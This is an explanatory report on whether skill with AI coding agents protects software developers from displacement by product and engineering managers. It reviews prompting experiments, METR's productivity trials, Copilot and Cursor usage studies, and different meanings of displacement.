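# Does skill with AI coding tools protect software developers from being displaced by managers and product managers?

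## What is the disagreement about?

Software companies usually divide work between people who build a product and people who coordinate the building. Software developers, also called software engineers, design, write and maintain the code. Product managers decide what the product should do and which features come first, and engineering managers run the teams of developers. People in these two coordinating roles mainly decide, assign and track what others build, and many of them write no code.

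AI systems now let product managers and developers attempt parts of each other's jobs. A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, then reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps. A product manager can use one to get a working program from a typed request, and a developer can ask a similar system to sort customer complaints or draft a plan. People in the industry disagree about who stands to lose.

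Some argue that developers are safer because their knowledge of software lets them get more out of AI. Others argue that AI lowers the skill needed both to build software and to coordinate the work, so developers' advantage shrinks or stops mattering.

### One small feature, from idea to use

Suppose an online shop's customers can't download their invoices, and business customers keep writing to the support desk for copies. The product manager notices this, talks to a few of them, weighs the request against other planned work and decides it is worth doing this month. The product manager then writes a short description of what the download should do, and a designer draws the page.

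The engineering manager chooses a developer for the job, agrees on a date and removes obstacles. They also spend much of their time hiring, coaching and appraising developers, though little of that work is visible in any single feature.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the developer's usual routine. The task is recorded in an issue tracker, a shared list on a platform such as GitHub. The developer works on a separate branch of the code to avoid disturbing colleagues, and saves the work in small labelled bundles called commits. When the feature is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. Other developers read it, ask for corrections and merge it. The team then packages the merged code into a release that customers can download. Afterwards, someone watches for errors, and the product manager checks whether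 customers have stopped writing to the support desk.

*AI and the Future of the Product Role* (Cagan, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that companies often call "product manager". A feature team product manager organizes people to deliver a feature that someone else has chosen. A product owner manages the engineers' queue of work. An empowered product manager is given a problem and a desired outcome, and uses prototypes and customer tests to find a solution. Cagan, a long-standing adviser to product teams, thinks that companies are already phasing out product owners and need fewer feature team product managers, while finding out what to build has become the bottleneck. That would explain why some industry leaders say the product role is dead and others call it the most important one.

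### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

AI entered this routine through autocomplete assistants, which suggest the next lines of code while a developer types. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists Deep TabNine (July 2019) as an early example, and GitHub Copilot was the first that developers adopted widely. The developer accepts, adapts and runs each suggestion, so the tool is of little use to someone who cannot read code. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT (November 2022) would write a snippet for anyone who asked, but the user still had to add it to the program and make it work there.

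Agents that work alongside a person arrived in early 2025, with Cursor and Claude Code among the best known. The user describes a task, and the agent moves through the project's files, edits several, runs the tests and tries again while the user watches and approves. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) distinguishes agents from code completion by their ability to break down a complex goal, call on outside tools such as search engines, execute code and refine the result with little human help. Programmers had built agents with the same design in 2023, including AutoGPT, but the models were too weak. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects.

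Agents that work alone came next. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer starts by assigning it an issue, as they would to a colleague. It runs in the cloud, finds the relevant code, makes and tests its edits, and returns a draft pull request for review. The distinction between the two kinds of agent has since become less clear. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the person supervises.

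Products such as Replit and Lovable offer agents mainly to people who are not developers. Many of their users practise vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an AI and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code.

As of late 2026, AI agents can finish software tasks on their own that would take a person hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models and found that the abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Results on everyday work are more mixed. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

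Part of the difference may come from how evaluators set the tasks. The evaluation group METR, which ran those tests, writes self-contained tasks that need no background. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

### What developers know, and what others know

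Coding skill is the ability to read, write and correct program code. For the invoice download, it means writing the function that turns an order into an invoice, or working out why the agent's version produces a blank page.

Software judgement is harder to define, but it includes design, testing and knowing what will break. A developer with good judgement asks whether a customer could open a stranger's invoice by changing a number in the web address, and whether the server will cope when every business customer logs in on the last day of the month. Asking these questions doesn't require writing code, but most people who think to ask them learned to do so by writing a lot of it. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss, who blogs as Seldo (2026), rates agents as very good at writing code and mediocre at the work that follows, including review, testing, deployment and monitoring,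 but assumes this weakness is temporary.

Domain expertise is command of the subject that a task is about, such as the tax law on what an invoice must show after a partial refund, or a particular body of code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives two examples of how far this expertise can differ from what a job title suggests. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong, is an expert at that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, is a beginner at Rust.

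A single piece of work can need different skills from different people. In *Will Claude Code ruin our team?*, the software founder Justin Jackson quotes Matt Stauffer, chief executive of the firm Tighten, on building an internal tool with a business development manager. They prompt the model live. Stauffer is better at prompting and reviewing, and the manager knows the domain better.

### Andreessen's standoff

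In early 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen described a "Mexican standoff" between coders, product managers and designers in *Marc Andreessen*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter. He said that every coder now believes AI lets them do the other two jobs, and that product managers and designers believe the same of themselves. Jackson replays the passage in a podcast episode also titled *Marc Andreessen*. In it, Andreessen says of the three beliefs, "They're actually all kind of correct", because AI has become good at many of the tasks in all three jobs.

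Jackson asked friends who run software teams whether they were seeing the same thing. One founder was seeing it mainly in product managers who wanted to write code. The president of an established software company, with a head of product and 15 engineers, said that on smaller projects the head of product was shipping many pull requests with no developer involved. The company had also stopped hiring specialists. These few anecdotes from one person's acquaintances show that this happens but are little evidence of how often.

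Andreessen's triangle leaves out engineering managers, but they are part of the dispute. Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, expects many employers to target routine business programming, either by having lower-paid product staff delegate the coding to AI or by having management instruct the AI directly.

### Three meanings of displacement

Andreessen does not think that the standoff ends in mass unemployment. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the whole idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect", and in the Lenny's Newsletter interview he argued that people should look at the loss of tasks, since a job outlasts the individual tasks in it. He and Dash agree that AI can now do much of the coding. They disagree about what follows, and some of that disagreement comes from the word "displacement", which can mean any of these:

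- fewer posts, when an employer cuts developers or stops replacing those who leave;
- lower pay, when the posts survive but the skill they call for has become less scarce;
- tasks passing to another role, when a product manager does what a developer used to do.

Tasks can move between roles without changing the number of jobs or the pay. At the company with 15 engineers, the head of product had taken over some of the engineers' work, and the president did not mention any engineer losing a job over it. Displacement can also run the other way. Cagan describes product owners losing jobs in a coordinating role, partly because engineers with agents no longer need as much help managing their queue.

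A fall in posts does not prove displacement either. Dash, who fears for ordinary programmers, also thinks plenty of companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs their owners already wanted. Fortune notes that many technology firms hired far too many people during the pandemic.

### The protective argument in four claims

The case for the developer starts with the work that agents leave to people. Dubey (2026), who runs an agency where agents write a large share of the code, describes that work in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code* as deciding what to build, checking it and taking responsibility for what ships. The argument is that checking the work and telling an agent precisely what to do both require coding skill and software judgement. On this view, a developer will produce more than a manager with the same agent, and more reliably, so an employer will want to keep the developer.

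The opposing argument is that deciding what to build, which is part of the same leftover work, is already a product manager's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Those people could as easily be managers as engineers. If agents also get better at checking, developers will have only a small advantage left. Anthropic's usage data gives some support for this, since people in other occupations succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. Agents can also take over parts of coordination, such as writing up and tracking tasks, which makes it easier for developers to work without a product manager and for anyone else to do the product manager's job. Jackson worries that everybody will crowd into the same small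 area of valuable work.

The protective argument depends on four claims:

1. Developers give AI better instructions than people without coding skill.
2. Because of this, developers get larger gains from AI.
3. People in coordinating roles cannot match them.
4. Larger gains keep a worker's job safe.

Researchers can test whether developers instruct AI better than managers and product managers do by giving both groups the same task and tool. But better instructions do not guarantee a larger gain, because the gain depends on what a person could do without AI. For example, a developer might need ten hours to build the invoice download by hand and two with an agent, while a product manager who could not build it by hand might need six hours with an agent. The developer would still be three times as fast, but the product manager would have gained more, and the shop could get the feature from either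 of them.

Whether managers and product managers can match developers will depend on the task. They need little software judgement to build a page that twenty colleagues will use for a week, but a great deal to build a payment system. Employers may not insist that they match developers, because six hours from a product manager who already understands the customers could be better value than two hours from a developer plus the meetings needed to explain the job.

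Whether larger productivity gains keep a job safe depends more on employers and customers than on skill. If developers work five times as fast, a company that wants a fixed amount of software needs only a fifth as many of them. But hiring could increase if cheaper software led customers to order far more of it. Voss takes this second view, assuming that there is no limit to how much software people need, but concedes that anyone who rejects that assumption will probably think the profession is doomed.

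## Do programmers give AI better instructions than non-programmers?

People who know more about programming tend to get better software from the same AI tool. The gap is wide between complete beginners and students who have taken one programming course, but modest between stronger and weaker students who have all taken one. Clear writing also seems to help, which matters here because writing is a large part of a product manager's job. Most of the experiments used students and small tasks, and the earliest used a model far weaker than the agents of late 2026.

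### Early experiments with beginners

Researchers who study prompting can't simply describe a task in words, because participants copy the description into the AI. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, showed participants examples instead. A participant might see that the list 2, 2, 2 and the number 3 should produce 8, 8, 8. They then had to work out the pattern and describe it in English. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turned the description into a short program, which a website tested automatically. Participants could change their description and try again.

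The 120 participants were students at three American institutions who had taken only one introductory programming course. Each attempted eight problems of the kind their course had covered. They eventually solved 57% of the problems, but only 24% of their individual attempts worked. In a small pilot, 19 students who had taken more than one course eventually solved about 69% of their problems.

Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, then gave four of the easier problems to 67 undergraduates who had never programmed, using the same website and model. The non-programmers solved 1.4 of the four on average, while the students with one course had solved 2.6. The non-programmers made more attempts per problem, and one submitted 90 prompts and solved two problems, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

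Some of those successes were luck, because a model can write different code each time it receives the same prompt. Feldman and Anderson therefore ran every prompt 20 times on a second model. The non-programmers' prompts produced correct code 9% of the time and the beginners' prompts 26% of the time.

In a survey afterwards, 28 of the 67 non-programmers mentioned trouble with wording, and one suspected they needed to know "a formula or computer language". If vocabulary were the main problem, a short glossary would remove much of the programmers' advantage.

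In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 953 prompts by students with one programming course, swapped everyday words for technical terms and vice versa, and ran the prompts again. Correcting the vocabulary rarely fixed a failing prompt. A few wrong words did harm, such as "print" where the program should "return" a value, because these are different instructions in programming.

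Missing information mattered much more. Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts, or "clues," that a model needed for each problem and checked which ones each prompt contained. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they included every clue, but only 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some of the successes with missing clues came from prompts that listed the expected answers.

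In one problem, the program had to calculate the total of a shopping bill. A student told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add the results and apply the sales tax. The program failed until the student added that the answer should have no more than two decimal places. Students who got stuck usually kept rephrasing what they had already written instead of looking for what they had left out.

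This finding is weaker evidence of a developer's advantage than it first appears. Rounding a bill to the nearest cent isn't programming knowledge, and an accountant or a product manager might well have thought of it sooner than a student. A programming course probably teaches a sense of which details a computer can't be trusted to guess, and the advantage can disappear on problems that don't require it. In one of Feldman and Anderson's problems, the program only had to count the "&" symbols in a list. The non-programmers' prompts worked 94% of the time and the beginners' prompts 58%.

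### The ETH Zurich study

If students who have taken a programming course write better prompts than students who haven't, the course may not be the reason, because students who choose programming may already be better at reasoning.

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) at ETH Zurich separately measured the programming knowledge, writing and reasoning of each of 100 university students. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The students had all passed an introductory computer science course, had already used AI for programming and had a good command of English. About half studied engineering or technology.

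Each student took three tests:

- a computer science test of 12 questions about reading and completing code, written in an invented notation so that knowing a particular programming language gave no advantage;
- a writing test, in which the student explained a technical concept to an educated non-expert in 300 to 450 words;
- a reasoning test of 16 puzzles, such as continuing a series of letters or rotating a shape.

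The students also built three small web applications by typing instructions to Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in May 2025. One task involved a meal planner, and another used a toy program with meaningless labels so that the model couldn't guess its purpose from them. For each task, the student tried out a working sample and then had to reproduce it or add a feature to it. They could see the application but not its code, which the website blurred as the model wrote it. One of the researchers then scored every feature without knowing whose work it was.

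Students with higher computer science scores built better applications, with a correlation of *r* = .39. For writing the correlation was .29. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship between two scores, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for:

- computer science: .39 × .39 ≈ .15, or about 15%;
- writing: .29 × .29 ≈ .08, or about 8%.

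Together the two accounted for about 21% of the variation between students. If the scores follow a bell curve and two of these students are picked at random, the one with the higher computer science score would build the better application about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Reasoning ability explained part of this. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues adjusted for the puzzle scores, the correlation for computer science fell to .28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation for writing fell to .19 and was no longer significant (*p* = .066). Computer science knowledge therefore seems to add something beyond reasoning ability, and the evidence for writing is weaker.

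Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the result either. Students who used chatbots more often were no better at computer science, and they built slightly worse applications (*r* = −.26), so frequent use didn't indicate skill at directing AI. The researchers don't know why frequent users did worse. Heavy use might weaken people's writing, or weaker writers might turn to chatbots more.

Prompt quality is a more likely explanation. An expert who didn't know the students' other scores graded their prompts for clarity and coherence, and these grades had a correlation of .48 with application quality. Thorgeirsson and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the main results, and a correlation can't prove that better prompts caused better applications.

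The study's design probably understates developers' advantage in two ways. All participants had taken a programming course, so the study compares stronger students with weaker ones and leaves out people who have never programmed. Participants also couldn't see the code, so computer science knowledge could help them only with thinking and describing. Thorgeirsson and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound for ordinary AI-assisted programming, where developers can also read and correct the code.

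### A password reset, step by step

The laboratory tasks are too small to show how software knowledge helps on a real feature. Suppose the online shop that needed an invoice download also needs to let customers reset a forgotten password.

A newcomer might type "add a password reset to the login page". The agent adds a "Forgot your password?" button that emails the customer a link to a form for choosing a new password. The newcomer tries it, logs in with the new password and considers the job done.

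A developer is more likely to begin with what could go wrong. Anyone who holds the emailed link can take over the account, so the link is in effect a temporary key. The developer might therefore ask for the following:

- The link contains a long random code, expires after 30 minutes and works only once.
- The page gives the same reply whether or not an email address belongs to a customer, so that strangers can't use it to find out who has an account.
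- Nobody can request more than a few resets an hour.
- A successful reset logs out every other device, in case a thief is already in the account.
- The agent uses the shop's existing email service and doesn't install another.

Each of these is a clue in Lucchetti and colleagues' sense. A person can write any of them in plain English, but has to know that the question exists.

Unlike the newcomer, who tested the case that should work, the developer also tests cases that should fail, by clicking the link a second time, trying it after an hour and entering an address that no customer has registered. The developer then reads the code, which can reveal problems that using the website would not. For example, if the agent has made the server write every reset link into its activity log, any employee who can open the log could take over a customer's account.

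When something breaks, the developer can also write a better second prompt. If customers report that the emails never arrive, the newcomer can only tell the agent to fix it, and the agent may start rewriting code that works. The developer sees in the email service's records that it is rejecting messages because nobody has verified the shop's address, and corrects that one setting.

The developer's advantage is limited even here. Password resets are so common that a good agent may take many of these precautions without being told, so detailed instructions matter more for features specific to one company. A product manager may also know things the developer doesn't. For example, the product manager is most likely to know whether several people at each business customer share one login, in which case logging out every other device would interrupt their work.

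### Who checks the code?

Non-developers seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. The three groups gave similar answers about quality, agreeing that the code is useful for quick prototypes but is often flawed and can look correct while hiding deeper problems.

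About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, while some non-developers but no professionals said they never do. When an error appeared, non-developers were more likely to ask the AI again, while professionals tended to look for the cause themselves. The typical non-developer agreed (4 on a five-point scale) that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code, while the typical professional disagreed (2).

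Practice explained differences in checking better than job title did. When Fawzy and colleagues also accounted for how long people had used the tools and how many hours a week they coded without vibe coding, being a professional made no significant difference. Each step up in hours of independent coding raised the odds of checking more often by about 15%.

These differences are modest and self-reported. The groups gave similar answers to several other questions, including whether they run code without checking it first. Fawzy and colleagues did not measure whether the people who checked found more faults. Asking the AI to try again may be a sensible way to work, and becomes more so as agents get better at finding their own mistakes.

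Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years' professional experience. Eleven of the 13 were doing more than fixing bugs, and all eleven controlled the design by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's. Nine, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. The survey respondents reported modifying the agent's code about half the time.

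Three of the 13 developers were working outside their own specialism and let the agent lead. They watched its decisions closely and tested what it produced, but didn't necessarily read the code. Two of them stopped the agent from installing extra software packages. One was building a login system, a task similar to the password reset, and reviewed the agent's plan to make sure each part could be tested. This suggests that software judgement can be useful even to a developer who isn't reading the code.

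Huang and colleagues didn't compare these developers with anyone else or measure whether close supervision led to better software. They recruited survey respondents from people active in AI projects on GitHub, who were probably keener on the tools than most developers. The fieldwork ended in October 2025, and later agents may need less supervision.

### Does the person need to be a programmer?

If an AI could direct another AI as well as a person can, the quality of human instructions would stop mattering. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can do this, using experiments with 737 people in total.

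The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe, by having an AI write the code that draws it. An instructor looked at the target picture and the best drawing so far and described in words what to change. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rewrote the code. In the next round, someone chose the better of the two latest drawings and gave a new instruction. This continued for 15 rounds. In one version people did the choosing and instructing, and in another GPT-5 did both. Separate volunteers rated how closely each drawing resembled the target.

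The drawings were equally good at the start of both versions, then improved under human guidance and got worse under AI guidance. By the final rounds the gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. People wrote short instructions about what to change, averaging 18 words. GPT-5 wrote long descriptions of fur, lighting and texture, averaging 755 words, and limiting it to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released by Anthropic and Google in late 2025, gave the instructions, the drawings also failed to improve from round to round, although Claude came closer to the human result.

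This is evidence that human direction helped with those models, but not that programmers give it best. Hu and colleagues recruited participants from the general British public without requiring programming skill, and they could guide the work because they could see whether a drawing looked like a giraffe. People also mattered more as instructors than as judges. When a person gave the instructions and GPT-5 chose between the drawings, the results were as good as when people did both.

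This is encouraging for product managers. Someone who can't read code may direct an AI perfectly well when the goal is clear and the result is visible. The password reset is a harder case because its most serious faults don't appear on the screen.

### The missing product managers

None of these researchers set out to recruit working product or engineering managers. Some managers may have been among the non-developers in the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, but nobody has reported their results separately. Students are a poor substitute because a product manager with ten years' experience may never have written a program, but has written hundreds of descriptions of what software should do.

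The ETH Zurich figures allow a rough estimate of how much that might help. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues put both skills into one model, students scored .36 standard deviations higher on the applications for each standard deviation of computer science skill, and .24 higher for each standard deviation of writing skill. So someone one standard deviation below average in computer science could match someone average in both by being about one and a half above average in writing. That is a lot, but within reach for a person who writes specifications every day. The calculation assumes that a pattern among students holds for working adults, and it leaves out general reasoning.

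The tasks were also small. Participants produced single functions, small applications or drawings, usually in a few minutes and with no existing code to fit in with. A real product has years of old code, and a change can break it in many ways, which should favour the developer.

Better models could narrow or widen the gap between programmers and newcomers. Codex needed to be told almost everything, while a newer agent can fill in more of what a newcomer leaves out, which would make differences in instructions matter less. But people also give newer agents much larger jobs, with more decisions to get wrong and more code to check. None of these experiments used the agents available in late 2026. The closest evidence about people at work comes from usage records, such as Anthropic's ratings of how much expertise users show in real Claude Code sessions.

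## Which developers gain most from AI coding tools?

The first AI coding tools helped junior developers most. With coding agents, developers who wrote little code before adopting one still raise their output by the largest percentage, but developers with more years of experience accept more of what an agent writes, and reviewers reject less of what active contributors submit. In a randomized trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down on projects they knew well.

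These findings differ partly because some researchers timed tasks, others counted code, and others recorded how often developers accepted the AI's code. The researchers also defined "experienced developer" differently.

### Autocomplete and junior developers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete assistant. Programmers wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript that had to pass automatic tests they could see, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, list this among several studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most. They doubt that the size of the effect carries over to ordinary work, because the task is unlike most of what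 developers do and AI models have probably seen many similar servers in their training data.

Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues studied developers doing their normal jobs, using data from separate Copilot trials run by Microsoft, Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. According to Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, Microsoft gave Copilot to a random group of developers and made the rest wait seven months, and Accenture did the same with a four-month wait. The manufacturer gave it to everyone within two months but staggered the start, so some teams had it up to six weeks before others.

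*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, published in *Management Science*, covers three trials with 4,867 developers in total. Access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%. The trials were individually noisy, and their estimates differed.

According to Walsh, recent hires and developers in junior posts gained most, completing 27% to 39% more tasks, while senior developers completed 8% to 13% more. Junior developers were also more likely to use Copilot, which Demirer thinks may explain part of the gap. Only about 60% of developers across the three companies were using it after a year. The researchers didn't see the code, so they couldn't check whether the extra tasks were done as well as the others.

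A tool that supplies routine knowledge should help novices most, because they have the least of it. For example, to write a function that turns an order into an invoice, a developer needs to know the command that formats a date, the library that makes a PDF file and the usual way to save one. A senior developer has typed these things hundreds of times. Suppose the function takes a senior two hours, including 15 minutes of looking things up, and a junior six hours, including three of looking things up. If autocomplete halves the time spent looking things up, the senior saves about 6% of the total time and the junior 25%.

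Autocomplete helps much less with the rest of the job, such as deciding which invoices a customer may see. Becker and colleagues cite a general version of this idea from economics, which treats AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. Who benefits then depends on which other parts of the problem the tool leaves unsolved. An agent leaves different parts unsolved than autocomplete does. It looks up the library, writes the function and runs it, but the developer still has to say what the function should do and judge whether it does it. Senior developers have had more practice at both, so one might expect them to gain more from agents than they did from autocomplete.

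### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to measure AI's effect on real work by highly skilled people, because most earlier experiments had used artificial tasks. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. The projects had very high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

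Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete.

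Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted for difficulty using the forecasts that developers made before the coin flip. The answer was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Developers took longer when they could use AI.

The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they expected to finish in about 46 minutes, thought afterward that they had taken 48, and actually needed about 71. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and both groups expected AI to save nearly 40% of the time. The developers' forecasts of how long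 each task would take correlated well with the actual times (0.59 without AI, 0.64 with it), but they misjudged how much difference AI would make.

METR's staff reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

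Two other explanations are more relevant to who gains. AI slowed these developers down more on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years may already know which three lines to change, and explaining the change to an AI can take longer than making it. Becker and colleagues caution that they had too little data to be sure of any single explanation. They also say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

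The slowdown might also have come from lack of practice with Cursor, which only 44% of the participants had used before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked 38% faster with AI. One person is weak evidence, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among the developers who had used Cursor before. They also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

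In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended work on new projects, where AI might have helped more, because it was hard to describe as a neat task. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work on which AI saves the most time.

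### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

That problem grew as the tools improved. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both intervals include zero.

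METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks AI probably helps more than they suggest. More developers now refused to join a study that would require them to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

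A study can miss large time savings if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the researchers will find no saving.

Agents also made time harder to record, because some developers started a second task while the agent worked on the first. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning AI use by developer instead of by task.

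The second trial doesn't settle whether familiarity with a project makes AI less useful. If the earlier explanation were right, the returning developers should have gained least, because they came from large, mature projects they knew well. They appear to have gained more than the newcomers, but only ten of them took part and the two groups' ranges overlap almost entirely.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's first group of developers believed they were working faster but were actually slower. METR's own staff, who know that history, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

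### Cursor's agent and years of experience

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied agents on a much larger scale using data from Cursor. The data covered 1,000 organizations and 86,665 developers, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way of generating code. Sarkar measured how much more output rose after that switch at 24 organizations that already had Cursor than at eight that didn't. This difference-in-differences method removes trends shared by both groups.

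Organizations with Cursor merged 39% more code changes per week than they would have without it. Developers did not undo these changes significantly more often over the next six months, which suggests the extra code was not obviously worse. The comparison group had only eight organizations, though, and a change can cause problems even if nobody reverses it. Demirer and colleagues cite a later version of Sarkar's paper, *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), among studies that report gains of 35% to 40%, so the main result seems to have held up.

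The 39% applies to whole organizations. To compare developers, Sarkar measured how often they accepted changes proposed by Cursor's agent. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that a developer with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation in this group) accepted the agent's code 6% more often. If a typical developer accepts 50 of every 100 changes, the more experienced one would accept about 53. The difference remained when Sarkar compared people in the same role, sector and level of seniority.

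Autocomplete showed the opposite pattern, with less experienced developers more likely to accept suggestions. Sarkar suggests that the important skill has shifted from typing code to instructing agents and evaluating their output. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. Developers who planned first also accepted more of the results. This fits the prompting experiments, where instructions failed mainly because they left out something the model needed.

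The effect is small, and a high acceptance rate doesn't always indicate skill. Designers in the same data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they may have asked for simpler things or reviewed the code less closely. Experienced developers might also accept more code because they choose better moments to use the agent, in which case their instructions would explain less of the effect.

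Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a second study by Cursor and Sarkar, covering 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Over that period, the average developer's weekly messages to the AI rose by 44%. Low-complexity requests grew by 22% and high-complexity requests by 68%. The growth in high-complexity requests came only after a delay of four to six weeks, perhaps because developers needed time to discover what the newer models could do. Requests about documentation, software architecture and code review grew by more than half, while requests about the look of a page grew by 15%.

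The study didn't compare junior and senior developers, and its message counts don't measure the quality of the work. But if requests are shifting towards architecture and review, that is work companies have usually given to senior people.

Engineers noticed a similar shift in their own jobs before agents were common. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. Of the participants, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly from creating code towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe call the new part of the job "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

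### Less active developers grow by the larger percentage

Demirer and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Sarkar. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier who never did. They counted commits and split the developers into four equal groups by their previous commit activity.

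In every generation of tools, the least active developers had the largest percentage increase in commits. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The figure in brackets is a rough estimate of the extra commits per week, calculated by multiplying the percentage by the group's average before adoption.

| Activity before adoption | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a person | Agents working alone |
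|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% (0.8) | +217% (0.9) | +105% (0.3) |
| Second quarter | +26% (0.9) | +113% (1.7) | +35% (0.5) |
| Third quarter | +21% (1.6) | +79% (3.3) | +17% (0.7) |
| Most active quarter | +21% (5.1) | +62% (12.8) | +7% (1.4) |

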